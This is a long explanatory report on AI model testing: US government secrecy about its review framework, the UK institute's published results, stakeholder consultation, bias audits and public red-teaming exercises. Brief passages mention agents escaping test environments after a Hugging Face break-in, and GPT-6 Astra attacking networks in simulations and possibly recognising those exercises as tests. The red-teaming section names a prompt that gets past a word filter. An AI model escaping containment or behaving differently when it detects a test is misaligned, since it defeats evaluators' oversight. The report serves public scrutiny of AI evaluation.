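CBS News reports that neither the administration nor the companies must release the findings of a government review or say whether they took part. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had submitted GPT-6 Astra and that the process was "productive". His statement did not include what the government tested, whether it objected to anything or what OpenAI changed as a result. California, by contrast, publishes its mileage requirement for robotaxis.

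Gold (2026) first reported, in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, that more than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House in early September to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy & Technology led the group. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy & Technology told CBS News that the public had a right to know how the government was interpreting the law.

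The coalition also complains that secrecy favours large companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that smaller and open-source developers were mostly absent from the August meetings. A small company with a powerful closed model has good reason to object, because its larger rivals can prepare for a review whose terms it hasn't seen. Open-source developers have less to prepare for if their models are exempt, but they can't read the exemption to check its scope. They may also want early access to other companies' models as trusted partners.

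### The lawsuit and the refusal

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from federal agencies, which must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. On 7 August Protect Democracy sent requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the White House science office, the Bureau of Industry and Security and the Treasury. It asked for the text of the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority behind the framework. It requested the same information about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse the administration launched in July to help AI companies and others find and repair software flaws.

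ONCD replied that it would need more than 20 days because it had limited resources to search for the records. On 1 September Protect Democracy sued all four bodies. The main claims in its complaint are allegations that no court has tested:

- The executive branch has created a "secret de facto regulatory regime" without identifying any law that allows it to.
- Companies left out of the framework can't know why, and the public can't tell whether favouritism decides who gets early access.
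- Information about the framework goes out of date within weeks, because each new model may pass through a review that nobody outside can examine.

The complaint also compares the government's secrecy with the response to the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published detailed accounts within about six weeks. Evaluators who read those accounts still can't tell whether the government's review checks for agents that escape from a test environment, so they don't know whether they are repeating its work or covering a gap in it. This argument is stronger than the general appeal to openness because it identifies who would use the information and how.

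The two sides reached an agreement in September, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request, but on 30 October ONCD refused to release anything. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported the refusal. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes in detail ONCD's letter and the attached list of 30 records, which total 60 pages.

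| Record | Pages | Grounds for withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July 2026 | 7 | National security; a law on sharing cybersecurity information; privileged government communications |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May 2026 | 7 | Privileged government communications |
| 28 emails and letters telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access, dated 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security; the same cybersecurity law; confidential business information |

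The list of secret records shows that officials were already approving trusted partners on 25 June, about five weeks before the date on the framework. On legal authority, the government cited only the draft order, which reportedly includes a discussion with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The June directive to Anthropic was not voluntary, so the administration couldn't explain it by arguing that a president needs no special law to ask companies to volunteer. The list contains no terms of participation for GOLD EAGLE, so either the agencies have no such document or they didn't find it.

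Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal by 6 November. In a FOIA case, the agency has to justify each exemption it claims, and the judge can read the records in private. But judges tend to defer to the government on national security, and one valid exemption is enough to withhold a record.

Political changes may get the documents released sooner. Sean Cairncross, who carried out the June order as National Cyber Director, lost his job in November, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. His successor is Kirsten Davies, the Defense Department's chief information officer. Democrats, who will take control of Congress in January 2027, already complain that the administration has been slow to explain recent computer outages and too deferential to technology companies. Congressional committees can subpoena records that a FOIA request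 can't reach, although the White House could resist a subpoena as well.

### How good the reasons for secrecy are

ONCD claims in its letter that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". Bot Mutiny's account doesn't explain how, but there is a plausible argument. For up to 30 days, the government has access to a model that may be better at breaking into computers than anything on the market. A foreign intelligence service would want to know where that model is, who can log in and how officials monitor access. It would also want the list of trusted partners, because a hospital group or power company with early access is probably easier to steal from than OpenAI. The companies also gave ONCD customer lists in confidence, and some might stop volunteering if the names came out.

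Those are good reasons to withhold the names and the security arrangements, but much weaker ones for withholding the rest of what a framework normally contains, such as who decides whether a model is covered, what the government can ask a company to change and what happens if the company refuses. An attacker gains little from knowing any of that. The order already made the 30-day period public, apparently without harm.

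Critics of the refusal distinguish secret rules from secret test questions, which developers could train for if the questions were public. In its complaint, Protect Democracy says it isn't seeking the classified benchmarks or the thresholds. Leaving out the thresholds was sensible because, although a threshold looks like a rule, a developer who knew it exactly could keep a model just below it.

The distinction between questions and rules doesn't settle whether to publish the list of trusted partners, which is neither. The public has a reason to want the list, because early access to a powerful model is worth money. Protect Democracy alleges in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) that the administration has a history of using regulation to play companies off against one another. Publishing the selection criteria would address some of that concern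 without giving attackers a list of targets. An inspector general, an official who investigates a federal agency from within, could check the names against the criteria in private.

Each legal exemption fits some of the records better than others. The government's privilege for internal discussion protects advice given before a decision, so it clearly fits an unfinished draft containing legal advice. It fits the finished framework less well, partly because the White House had already shown the framework to outside companies. The administration also claims a separate privilege for presidential communications, but in 2013 a federal court in Washington ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid that officials had circulated widely. The cybersecurity law protects information that companies share with the government about threats and defences, so it isn't obvious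 how it covers rules the government wrote.

The government's national security claim is the most likely to succeed, but that exemption covers only classified information, which is hard to reconcile with what the official told Axios in August. Officials can classify a document after somebody requests it, under stricter conditions than usual. If they did so here, a court might ask what had changed between August and October. The government also claims that it can't release even part of any record, which is hard to believe of a seven-page framework whose main features have been in the news since August.

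### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety that provides for internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding.

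On 3 December the administration met the signatories: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates the White House announced afterwards.

| Date | What the companies agreed | What the public is due to see |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety | Nothing stated |
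| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls, including controls that keep models from reaching other systems in unexpected ways | The announcement |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Nothing stated |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance | Nothing stated |

Nothing announced so far requires a company or its auditor to publish audit findings, though companies may choose to, and state laws will make some related information public. An auditor could find serious faults in December and report them to the company that hired it, and the public would know only that an audit had taken place.

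The order of the dates is also odd, because the companies are to hire auditors a month before they must have their own minimum standards. An auditor can check whether a company follows its own standard, but passing the audit means little if the standard is low, so readers would need to see the standard along with the result.

The companies could publish a lot without revealing any secrets. Every company listed on an American stock exchange publishes its auditor's opinion on its accounts, usually a few pages on what the auditor examined, which standards it applied and whether it found a material problem, while the detailed working papers stay private. An equivalent opinion on model safety would give the public something definite to hold a company to. But the law requires listed companies to publish the auditor's opinion, and the accord has no legal force.

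### What the UK institute publishes

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is also worried about cyberattacks and weapons, but it has continued to publish. Its first published results, in May 2024, identified five models only by the names of colours. By 2026 it was naming models and reporting unfavourable results, such as GPT-6 Astra's supply-chain attacks in simulated exercises.

AISI discloses weaknesses in its tests, such as the configuration error in the simulated company network Zero Energy and the possibility that Astra had recognised the supply-chain exercises as simulations. These caveats let readers judge the figures and make the figures more credible, since an institute that wanted only to alarm people would have left the caveats out.

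AISI also publishes Inspect, free software for running evaluations of AI models. Other testers can use it with their own questions.

When AISI set out its approach in early 2024, it said it would keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation and publish only a selection of its results, leaving out proprietary, sensitive and national security information. Readers can see how a named model did on one exercise but usually can't inspect the exercise. They also can't tell how many other tests AISI ran on the same model, or which models it tested without reporting anything. Medical journals had a similar gap before researchers began registering trials. AISI could narrow the gap by listing every model it has tested, even where it has to withhold the result.

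Timing is another limit, since the Zero Energy results came out two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale. The delay gave AISI time to check its work and may have given defenders a chance to prepare, but the first customers chose the model without seeing the results.

| | United States since June 2026 | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Which models the government has tested | Known only if a company says so | Known if AISI publishes on them |
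| Results | None from the testing centre | Success rates for named models |
| Test conditions | An outline, from people briefed on the meetings | Number of runs, safeguards on or off, known faults |
| Test questions and methods | Classified | Mostly confidential |
| What follows from a bad result | In a framework the government won't release | No fixed rule |

One weakness of the British system is that AISI isn't a regulator and doesn't certify models as safe. The public can learn that GPT-6.2 Astra took over a network in every run, but not whether any result would have kept it off the market. It isn't clear that the American framework does better, because outsiders can't read it.

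Britain's experience is relevant to the American fear that companies will stop volunteering models for testing if the government publishes the results. OpenAI still let AISI test a version of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November, after AISI had published the unflattering September figures on GPT-6 Astra. But there were also the reports in September that OpenAI and Anthropic might withhold new models from AISI, and it isn't known whether publication had anything to do with this. AISI can't require companies to provide models, so a company that dislikes what AISI publishes can stop sending them.

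## Who is consulted about testing now

People who read AISI's reports can learn how a model did on a test, but they have no part in choosing the next one. Companies that build AI systems consult some outsiders, mostly users and customers, but usually after deciding what the system is for.

### Whom AI developers ask

The best figures come from *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025), which surveyed 130 people working on AI systems and then interviewed ten of them. Most respondents (99) came through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and the rest through social media. Each answered most of the questions about one real system they had worked on, so those answers describe what they did rather than what they consider good practice.

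Of 130 respondents, only five (4%) had involved the general public, although 36 (28%) said their system affected it. At least 31 of those 36 had therefore left the public out. 11% had involved people whom a system affects but who don't use it, such as the subject of an automated background check, while 32% said their system affected such people.

The figure rests on only five people, so the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%. The invitation probably pushed the figure up, because it mentioned stakeholder involvement and so attracted people interested in it. The sample was also mostly male and British. Kallina and colleagues report that developers were no more likely to involve a group when they expected the system to affect it. That finding is weak for the general public, because a statistical test on five cases would miss all but a very large difference.

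Developers mostly involved people who matter to sales. End users took part in 58% of cases and outside experts in 23%. The most common methods were trying out a prototype (42%) and usability testing (41%), in which a developer watches someone use the product and notes where they get stuck. If a company builds software that ranks job applicants, a recruiter who tries the prototype can say that the ranking is hard to read, and the company will probably fix it. Applicants might have asked why the software marks people down for a gap in employment, but the company didn't consult them.

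Eight of the ten people Kallina and colleagues interviewed said that outsiders mostly came in late, and one said his team approached them once it had something to "give away or show". Nearly all said that their own managers or a customer's had set the system's objective. None had worked out the objective with users or affected people, and only three had used outsiders' views to check whether it was worth pursuing. The researchers didn't ask who sets the pass mark for a test, but outsiders who come in after the objective is fixed are unlikely to be the ones who do.

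Respondents named the development team (44%), senior executives (35%) and the legal department (35%) as the people who decide whom to involve. Only 14% named somebody responsible for ethics.

### Interviews before and since

An earlier set of interviews produced similar findings. For *Going public* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British body that studies the social effects of data and AI, interviewed nine people in commercial AI laboratories and three experts on public participation. The interviews ran from spring 2022 to the following winter, so most took place before ChatGPT drew public attention to such companies. Interviewees named 19 ways of involving the public, from surveys to cooperatives, but said their companies rarely used any. The most common was a quick consultation on a product or research decision, late in development.

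The people consulted were often specialists in law, education or health rather than members of the public. One employee of a large company said that these specialists signed non-disclosure agreements and that their work became the company's property. An expert who signs such an agreement may well improve a test, but can't tell anyone if the company ignores her advice.

Companies ran some public exercises in those years, though not on how to test their systems. In 2022, for example, Meta and Stanford University brought together several thousand people from more than 30 countries to discuss policies on bullying and harassment. The agenda did not include the algorithms that choose what people see.

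*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. Studies from before 2022 contain little evidence that developers involved users in responsible AI work, but those from 2023 onwards describe users helping to test and audit systems and to find unusual failures that company staff had missed. Some companies also use the incidents that users report to customer service in their audits. Users' involvement was still mostly indirect, through staff who research how people use the product, and it usually came after the main features were finished. The review covers studies published up to August 2025, most of which drew their participants from the United States or Europe.

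Some companies do involve outsiders in testing. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) mentions that Twitter offered rewards in 2021 to people who found bias in its picture-cropping program, and that OpenAI has set up a network of outside testers. In a field trial of several weeks, people using a tool called WeAudit found subtle failures in image generators, and developers said they could act on the reports. In each case the company still chose which system to open up and what to do with the findings. According to *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), communities that AI systems harm are often absent from organised attempts to make models misbehave, or included only as a token.

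Leaving people out can change what gets tested, because different groups care about different things. Deng and colleagues cite a survey in which AI practitioners were more likely than the American public to put fairness ahead of performance, while the public gave more weight to safety and privacy. If practitioners alone write a test plan, it could reflect their priorities even if no one decided that it should.

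### Projects that give outsiders some influence

*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) maps 131 AI projects in which affected people, their representatives or frontline workers could influence decisions. It records the stages at which they could do so, and many projects count at more than one.

| Stage | Projects (of 131) |
|---|---|
| Defining the problem | 85 |
| Governance, including oversight | 72 |
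| Evaluation | 57 |
| Collecting data | 37 |
| Deployment | 33 |
| Design | 24 |
| Training the model | 16 |
| Developing the model | 9 |

Of these projects, 44% let people influence evaluation and 55% let them influence governance. These shares are much higher than the survey's 4% because the two studies counted different things. Mushkani left out user testing that gave people no influence over decisions, which probably excludes most of what the survey's respondents were doing. He also concentrated on public, civic and humanitarian work rather than commercial products. The map therefore describes what happens once an organisation decides to share some influence, and can't be used to estimate how often organisations decide to.

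The United States has 35 of the projects, the United Kingdom 16, Canada 13 and Kenya 7, together more than half of the total. Mushkani warns that the searches were mainly in English and German, so projects documented in other languages are easy to miss.

On paper, many of the projects give people a good deal of power. Communities lead 39, another 26 involve joint design, and 22 give people a part in governance. But a community that leads its own project has no power over a test that Waymo or OpenAI runs. The arrangements closest to that kind of power are rarer. The public takes part in an audit in six projects and shares control in three. The codes are based on public documents, often the projects' own accounts, and Mushkani gave 25 projects the lowest of three grades for evidence.

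### Allegheny County's screening tool

When someone calls the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to report that a child may be at risk, software called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool scores the family using records the county already holds. A call screener then considers the score when deciding whether to investigate. The county introduced the tool in August 2016.

The county says in its published answers to common questions that community engagement was "a priority for the County throughout the project", and that it held six meetings about the tool, three of them early on. It also commissioned an ethics review and evaluations by outsiders. The ethics reviewers concluded that it was hard to object to using the most accurate predictor available, and that not using it would itself raise serious ethical problems. Their argument has some force, because call screeners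 judged families before the tool existed and would still do so without it.

Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, read eight documents about the tool, from the county's 2014 request for bids to a 2024 evaluation. One of them lists the people consulted: county staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. None of the documents lists a family with data in the system as a participant. At the community meetings, people discussed whether the tool would collect new data about families, and the presenters said it would use only data the county already had.

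Some families object more fundamentally that the tool treats poverty as a sign of dangerous parenting. Researchers documented this objection in a 2019 study, but Pandey and Saxena didn't find it in any county document, even as something the county had considered and rejected. They argue that the county had settled whether to have a decision tool before consultation began, because it had already asked companies to bid to supply one. The meetings could therefore deal only with how the tool would work.

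The choice of tests followed from that. In 2024 the county evaluated how accurately the tool classified families and how its use affected Black and white children. Both measurements are important. An independent study had found that the software alone would have produced a 20% disparity in how often the county investigated Black and white children, and that call screeners cut it to 9% by using their own judgement. But even perfect scores on both measures would not resolve the families' objection, because neither bears on whether poverty should count against a parent.

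Pandey and Saxena worked from documents, not recordings of the meetings, so a parent may have raised this objection and an official may have left it out of the summary. The objection reached at least one of the tool's developers, because the lead author of the county's report on building it also co-wrote the 2019 study. The tool had been in use for more than two years when that study came out.

### San Francisco's robotaxis

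The objectors in San Francisco, including the city government, got a long public hearing. On 10 August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission voted 3–1 to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides at any hour throughout the city. Until then, Cruise could charge for such rides only at night and in part of the city, and Waymo could charge only with a safety driver on board.

The city's transport agencies and fire department had objected for months. That year, firefighters had recorded more than 50 cases of driverless cars getting in their way. The city wanted the service to grow in steps, with more data from the companies on cars that stopped in traffic, but it didn't ask for a ban. The commission postponed the vote twice and then heard more than six hours of comments. Taxi drivers spoke against the expansion, and disabled people spoke on both sides.

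Genevieve Shiroma, the commissioner who voted no, thought the commission knew too little about the cars' effect on emergency crews. John Reynolds, a former lawyer for Cruise, voted yes. He said the commission did not yet have the data to compare the cars with human drivers, but he believed they could make the roads safer. The commission therefore decided that the cars were ready for full service without the comparison most passengers would care about.

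| Who | What they could do about the expansion |
|---|---|
| Public Utilities Commission, whose members the governor appoints | Approve or refuse it |
| California DMV | Restrict or suspend the companies' permits |
| City agencies, including the fire department | File objections and speak |
| Residents, taxi drivers and disabled people | Speak |

There is a reasonable case for giving the state this power. If every town could refuse robotaxis, the cars might have to stop at each city limit. The commissioners also answer to voters indirectly, through the governor. But the people who would share their streets with the cars had far less influence over the commissioners' vote than the state's voters as a whole, most of whom live elsewhere.

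Six days after the vote, the city attorney asked the commission to suspend its decision. The next day a Cruise car collided with a fire engine on its way to an emergency. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and Cruise complied. The city had warned about fire engines for months, but the state acted only after a collision. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits that October, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, while Waymo's expansion stayed in force.

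### Why consultation is rare and late

The reason people in the industry most readily give for limited public participation is that it takes time, staff and payments to participants. The Ada Lovelace Institute's interviewees said that product teams' schedules leave no room for it. Participants who try to make a model produce abuse also have to read that abuse, which *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) describes as a strain on them.

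Cost can't be the whole explanation, because the same companies pay for usability tests. They seem to spend money on outsiders whose opinions help sell the product. Kallina and colleagues also read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, such as UN bodies and campaign groups. Twenty-six of the organisations recommended involving outsiders partly to shift power towards the people a system affects, but only 11% of the survey's respondents gave that as a reason. Eight of the ten interviewees said that what they learned from outsiders could conflict with the company's commercial interests. One, who had identified a serious risk to a vulnerable group, said his managers cared only about bad press.

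General-purpose models make it harder to decide whom to consult. A company that makes a medical device knows which patients and nurses to ask, but one that makes a chatbot for hundreds of millions of people has no obvious group to consult. Interviewees told the Ada Lovelace Institute that they didn't know how to consult people about a system without a definite use.

Secrecy makes consultation late as well as rare. Before launch, companies don't want competitors to hear about a product, so they consult few people and have them sign confidentiality agreements. After launch they have less to hide and can consult anyone, but by then they have finished most of their tests. Companies also keep quiet about the consultations they do hold. One interviewee feared that any attempt, however well meant, would be criticized publicly. According to one interviewee, this secrecy may also slow the spread of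 consultation methods, because companies can't copy methods they don't know about. Government secrecy can limit consultation too. People outside the August 2026 meetings couldn't comment on the White House's framework for reviewing models because they hadn't seen it.

Few laws require developers to consult the public about tests. SB 53 lets the largest AI developers write their safety frameworks without consulting anyone, whereas US rules on emergency medical research require researchers to consult the local community. Legal duties seem to influence companies. In the survey, 28% of respondents said they involved outsiders to meet legal requirements, and those who did ranked this as their second most important reason.

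In Oakland, across the bay from San Francisco, the city council may approve new surveillance technology for the police only after considering the recommendation of a citizens' privacy commission and deciding that the benefits outweigh the costs. Because this is a legal duty, officials can't skip consultation or hold it afterwards. But the commission consisted of nine volunteers without full-time staff, and a campaign group went to court claiming that the police had not given it the documents it asked for.

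Even when people are consulted, usually nobody has to respond to what they say. In 2020 the activist Tawana Petty told Detroit's council that the city was using facial recognition on Black residents while mainly white cities were banning it. The council extended the contract. One member gave a reason, that victims of crime wanted every available tool, but didn't address Petty's argument. A Canadian project used community workshops to help train an image generator for designing public spaces. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) reports that the project's published records don't link specific comments to specific changes. Participants can't tell whether they had an effect, and an organisation that ignored every comment could publish much the same records and cite the workshops as evidence that it had listened.

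Outsiders sometimes have more effect when they act without being consulted. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026), a study of why organisations abandon AI systems or never build them, lists both organised resistance and feedback the organisation requested as possible reasons.

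## Whether different testers find different faults

Consulting more people takes time and money, so a company may reasonably ask whether outsiders would find anything its own staff miss. People who want to include outsiders for their knowledge assume they would. Researchers have checked this by testing the same system on different groups of people, having hundreds of people judge the same outputs, and inviting the public to attack AI models.

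### Speech recognition

Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested five commercial speech-to-text programs from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. They used recorded interviews with 73 Black speakers from Washington DC, Rochester in New York State and Princeville in North Carolina, and 42 white speakers from two parts of California. They took 2,141 short clips from each group, matched by length and the speaker's age and gender, and compared the programs' transcripts with human transcripts.

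The usual measure is the word error rate, the number of words a program gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words the speaker said. If someone says "my mother was a teacher" and the program writes "my brother was teacher", it makes two errors in five words, a rate of 40%. The average rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's program was the most accurate, with 27% and 15%, and Apple's the least, with 45% and 23%. About 23% of the Black speakers' clips had an average error rate above 50%, compared with 1.6% of the white speakers' clips.

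A company that had tested its program only on the Californians would have reported an error rate of about 19%. If it had tested everyone and published one average, the figure would have been 27%. A Black customer could not have learned from either figure what error rate to expect.

Koenecke and her colleagues also looked for the cause. The programs' vocabularies contained at least 98% of the words that each group used, so unfamiliar words could not explain the gap. Publicly available language models, which predict the next word in a sentence, predicted the Black speakers' words slightly better on average, although they did poorly on some constructions, such as "he a pastor". The researchers then found 206 short phrases that Black and white speakers had said in the same words, such as "and my mother was a". The programs still made about twice as many errors on the Black speakers' versions,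 so the problem was in how they processed the sounds. The researchers thought this was probably because developers had trained the programs on too few recordings of Black speakers.

The median error rate for Black speakers was 38% in Princeville, 31% in Washington and 20% in Rochester, where it was close to the 18% and 15% in the two Californian areas. Speakers in Rochester used about five features of African American Vernacular English per 100 words, compared with about 19 in Princeville. A company that had recruited Black testers only in Rochester would have found hardly any gap and might have announced that its program worked equally well for everyone.

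Some of the gap in the 2020 study may have been due to region, because all the white speakers came from California and all the Black speakers from the East. Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, avoided this problem by using only speakers from Washington State. They had four programs transcribe word lists read by 16 people, four from each of four groups, including Mexican Americans and members of the Yakama, a Native American people.

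| Speakers | Amazon | Apple | Google | IBM | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7% | 14% | 16% | 21% | 15% |
| African American | 9% | 24% | 26% | 21% | 20% |
| Yakama | 12% | 24% | 23% | 23% | 21% |
| Mexican American | 13% | 24% | 21% | 35% | 23% |

The gap between Black and white speakers is smaller in this study than in the 2020 one, and IBM's program has none. That isn't good evidence of progress, because reading a list of words is very different from talking in an interview, and with four speakers per group one unusual voice can change the average. The researchers ran the programs in 2022, so the results don't cover the speech recognition in products on sale now. The study is more useful for showing what happens when testers add groups. The highest average error rate was for Mexican Americans, whom the 2020 comparison had left out, and IBM's program did much worse with them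 than with Black or white speakers.

An error rate also leaves out people a program can't serve at all. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) points out that a program may not offer Wolof, Igbo or Haitian Creole. Speakers of those languages then have no transcript to score, so an accuracy test would never record the problem.

Koenecke and her colleagues asked developers to measure such gaps regularly and publish their progress. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares AI incidents with what companies have disclosed, lists the 2020 finding as "missed" because the five companies did not disclose the disparity before or after the study. Some may have measured it privately, but their customers learned of it from university researchers.

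### Pedestrian detectors

A self-driving car that fails to detect a pedestrian may kill her. Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023), in *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, tested eight programs that detect pedestrians in photographs taken from cars. The researchers, from Peking University, University College London and King's College London, used 8,311 images from four collections. Two people labelled the pedestrians by apparent age and gender, and a third settled their disagreements. The researchers then counted how many pedestrians in each group the programs missed.

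They revised the paper in 2024. The table gives the revised averages for the eight programs.

| Pedestrians | Missed, all images | Missed by day | Missed at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 23.8% | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 43.9% | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Men | 20.3% | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Women | 21.5% | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| Light-skinned people | 30.2% | 27.3% | 47.2% |
| Dark-skinned people | 29.7% | 27.2% | 44.0% |

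All eight programs missed children more often than adults. Choosing the most accurate program wouldn't solve the problem, because one of the two best, Faster R-CNN, missed 5% of adults and 26% of children. Children are smaller, so they take up fewer pixels, and the programs tend to miss small figures. The 2019 audit *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* also found that detectors did clearly worse on children.

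In the first version of the study, the researchers reported that the programs missed dark-skinned people 7.5 percentage points more often than light-skinned people, and they put this in the title. In the revised version, titled *Bias Behind the Wheel*, the programs missed light-skinned people 0.4 points more often on average. The figure for children barely changed, from 19.7 points to 20.1. Anyone who cites the study for a racial gap in pedestrian detection is relying on a result the researchers no longer report.

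A single average would have hidden the result for children almost completely. Only 591 of the 20,115 people with an age label were children, about 3%, so the overall miss rate is about 24.3%, half a percentage point above the rate for adults. The small number of children also makes the detailed figures less certain. For example, the rate for children at night is based on only about 70 children.

The eight programs are detectors that academics often study, not companies' finished systems, and they work from single camera images. A car's camera records the same child in many successive frames, and many test cars also carry radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser light. A commercial system might therefore miss far fewer children, or it might have the same weakness in a milder form. The public can't find out from the figures California collects on system failures, immobilisations and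 hard braking, because companies don't have to report how well their cars detect children. A company could answer the question by running the same test with adult and child dummies and publishing both results.

### Who judges what is unsafe

A speech recognition system's output can be checked against what the speaker said, but whether a chatbot's reply is harmful depends partly on who reads it. Developers often ask three to five people to rate each reply and treat the majority view as correct.

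For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 Americans rate each of 350 conversations in which people had deliberately tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. The questions covered harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political views and breaches of policy. The researchers aimed for equal numbers of raters in each age and ethnic group, but the youngest age group ended up much the largest. They discarded the answers of 19 raters who had worked suspiciously fast or given every conversation the same label, which left 104.

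In-house safety experts also labelled each conversation and disagreed with the majority of raters on 34% of them. The experts called 30% of the conversations unsafe when most raters thought them safe, and the reverse was true of 4%. A company that replaced its experts with a majority vote of the public would have passed many more of these conversations.

Part of the difference comes from how the ratings are counted. About a third of all ratings were "unsafe", which is seldom enough for a majority on any one conversation. Suppose that 20 of the 23 Black raters call a reply unsafe, and so do 20 of the other 81 raters. Only 40 of 104 people have objected, so the majority verdict is "safe", though almost nine in ten Black raters disagree. A developer that investigates any reply that at least half of some group objects to will catch this one, but it will also get more false alarms, especially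 from small groups such as the 13 multiracial raters, where seven objections would be enough.

It is harder to say which groups see things differently. Latino raters agreed with one another most by one measure, but white raters did by two others. Aroyo and her colleagues say that some demographic traits matter more than others, and that more work is needed to separate sincere disagreement from carelessness or badly worded questions.

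In a larger study two years later, *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) asked 637 people to judge 1,000 AI-generated images alongside the prompts that produced them. They divided the raters into 30 groups by combinations of gender, three age bands and five ethnicities, and people from at least 20 of the groups rated each image. Raters said how harmful they found the image and, separately, how harmful they thought other people would find it.

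Agreement among all the raters was low, at 0.24 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers chose these images because earlier judges had disagreed about them, so raters would probably agree more on ordinary images.

The gaps between groups were small. If a Black rater and a white rater judge comparable images, the Black rater gives the higher score for personal harm about 57% of the time, counting ties as half, where 50% would mean no difference. The figure for women compared with men was 55%. Between the youngest and oldest age bands it was 50.3%, a difference that is statistically detectable in so much data but too small to matter in practice. Knowing a rater's ethnicity, gender or age therefore does little to help a company predict that person's ratings.

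The differences were clearer when the researchers combined categories such as race and age. They divided the agreement within each group by its agreement with everyone else, so a score above 1 means that members agree with one another more than with outsiders. Black raters scored 1.12 overall, but those under 28 scored 1.39 and those aged 28 to 43 scored 1.30. No other group's score was clearly above 1 after the researchers adjusted for the number of comparisons. Even a score of 1.39 leaves plenty of disagreement within the group, so two or three young Black raters may not represent the rest. If the group's agreement with outsiders were 0.20, for example, its members' agreement with one another would be only 0.28.

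The wording of the question also mattered. When raters had to say how harmful other people would find an image, the gap between Black and white raters shrank from 57% to 53%, and the gap between women and men from 55% to 52%. Many companies train their raters to apply a written policy instead of giving their own reactions. This makes the ratings more consistent, but it probably also removes some of the differences that companies recruit diverse raters to find.

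The researchers balanced the raters by gender, age and ethnicity but not by religion, although some of the images were about religion, with prompts such as "muslim drinking". Their data may therefore be of little help for learning whether Muslims judge the image from that prompt differently from other people.

This kind of study is inexpensive. Rastogi and her colleagues paid each rater $22.50 and recruited 23 to 25 people for each of the 30 groups, which comes to roughly $16,000 before the recruitment website's fees. That weakens the argument that companies exclude outsiders because of the cost, at least for judging outputs. Repeating the study for every new model and every kind of harm would cost much more.

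### Public attacks on AI models

Red-teaming means looking for a system's weaknesses by trying to make it fail. Companies usually give the job to their own staff or to hired specialists, but since 2023 organisers have also opened it to the public.

The best-known exercise took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, after the White House announced that leading developers would take part. Attendees each had 50 minutes to attack models from eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They chose from 21 tasks, such as getting a model to give false information. The organisers reported 2,244 participants and more than 17,000 conversations, and counted about 15% of the conversations as successful attacks.

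Everyone was trying to make the models fail, so that figure doesn't measure how often they go wrong in ordinary use. It also mixes easy tasks with hard ones and experienced hackers with beginners. A group of specialists might have succeeded far more often, or found fewer kinds of failure. Nobody can tell from the event, because no such group attacked the same models under the same rules.

Adversarial Nibbler, an online exercise that began in July 2023 and supplied the images for Rastogi and her colleagues' study, provides slightly better evidence. Participants looked for prompts that made image generators produce something unsafe, and they submitted more than 6,000 pairs of prompts and images. Five people trained in safety policy then judged each pair. For some pairs, most of these judges thought the image was safe although the participant had called it unsafe. Some of those participants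 were probably wrong, but others may have seen a harm that the policy didn't cover. The researchers filed one prompt, "neighbour wife", under sexual content, and a filter for forbidden words wouldn't stop it.

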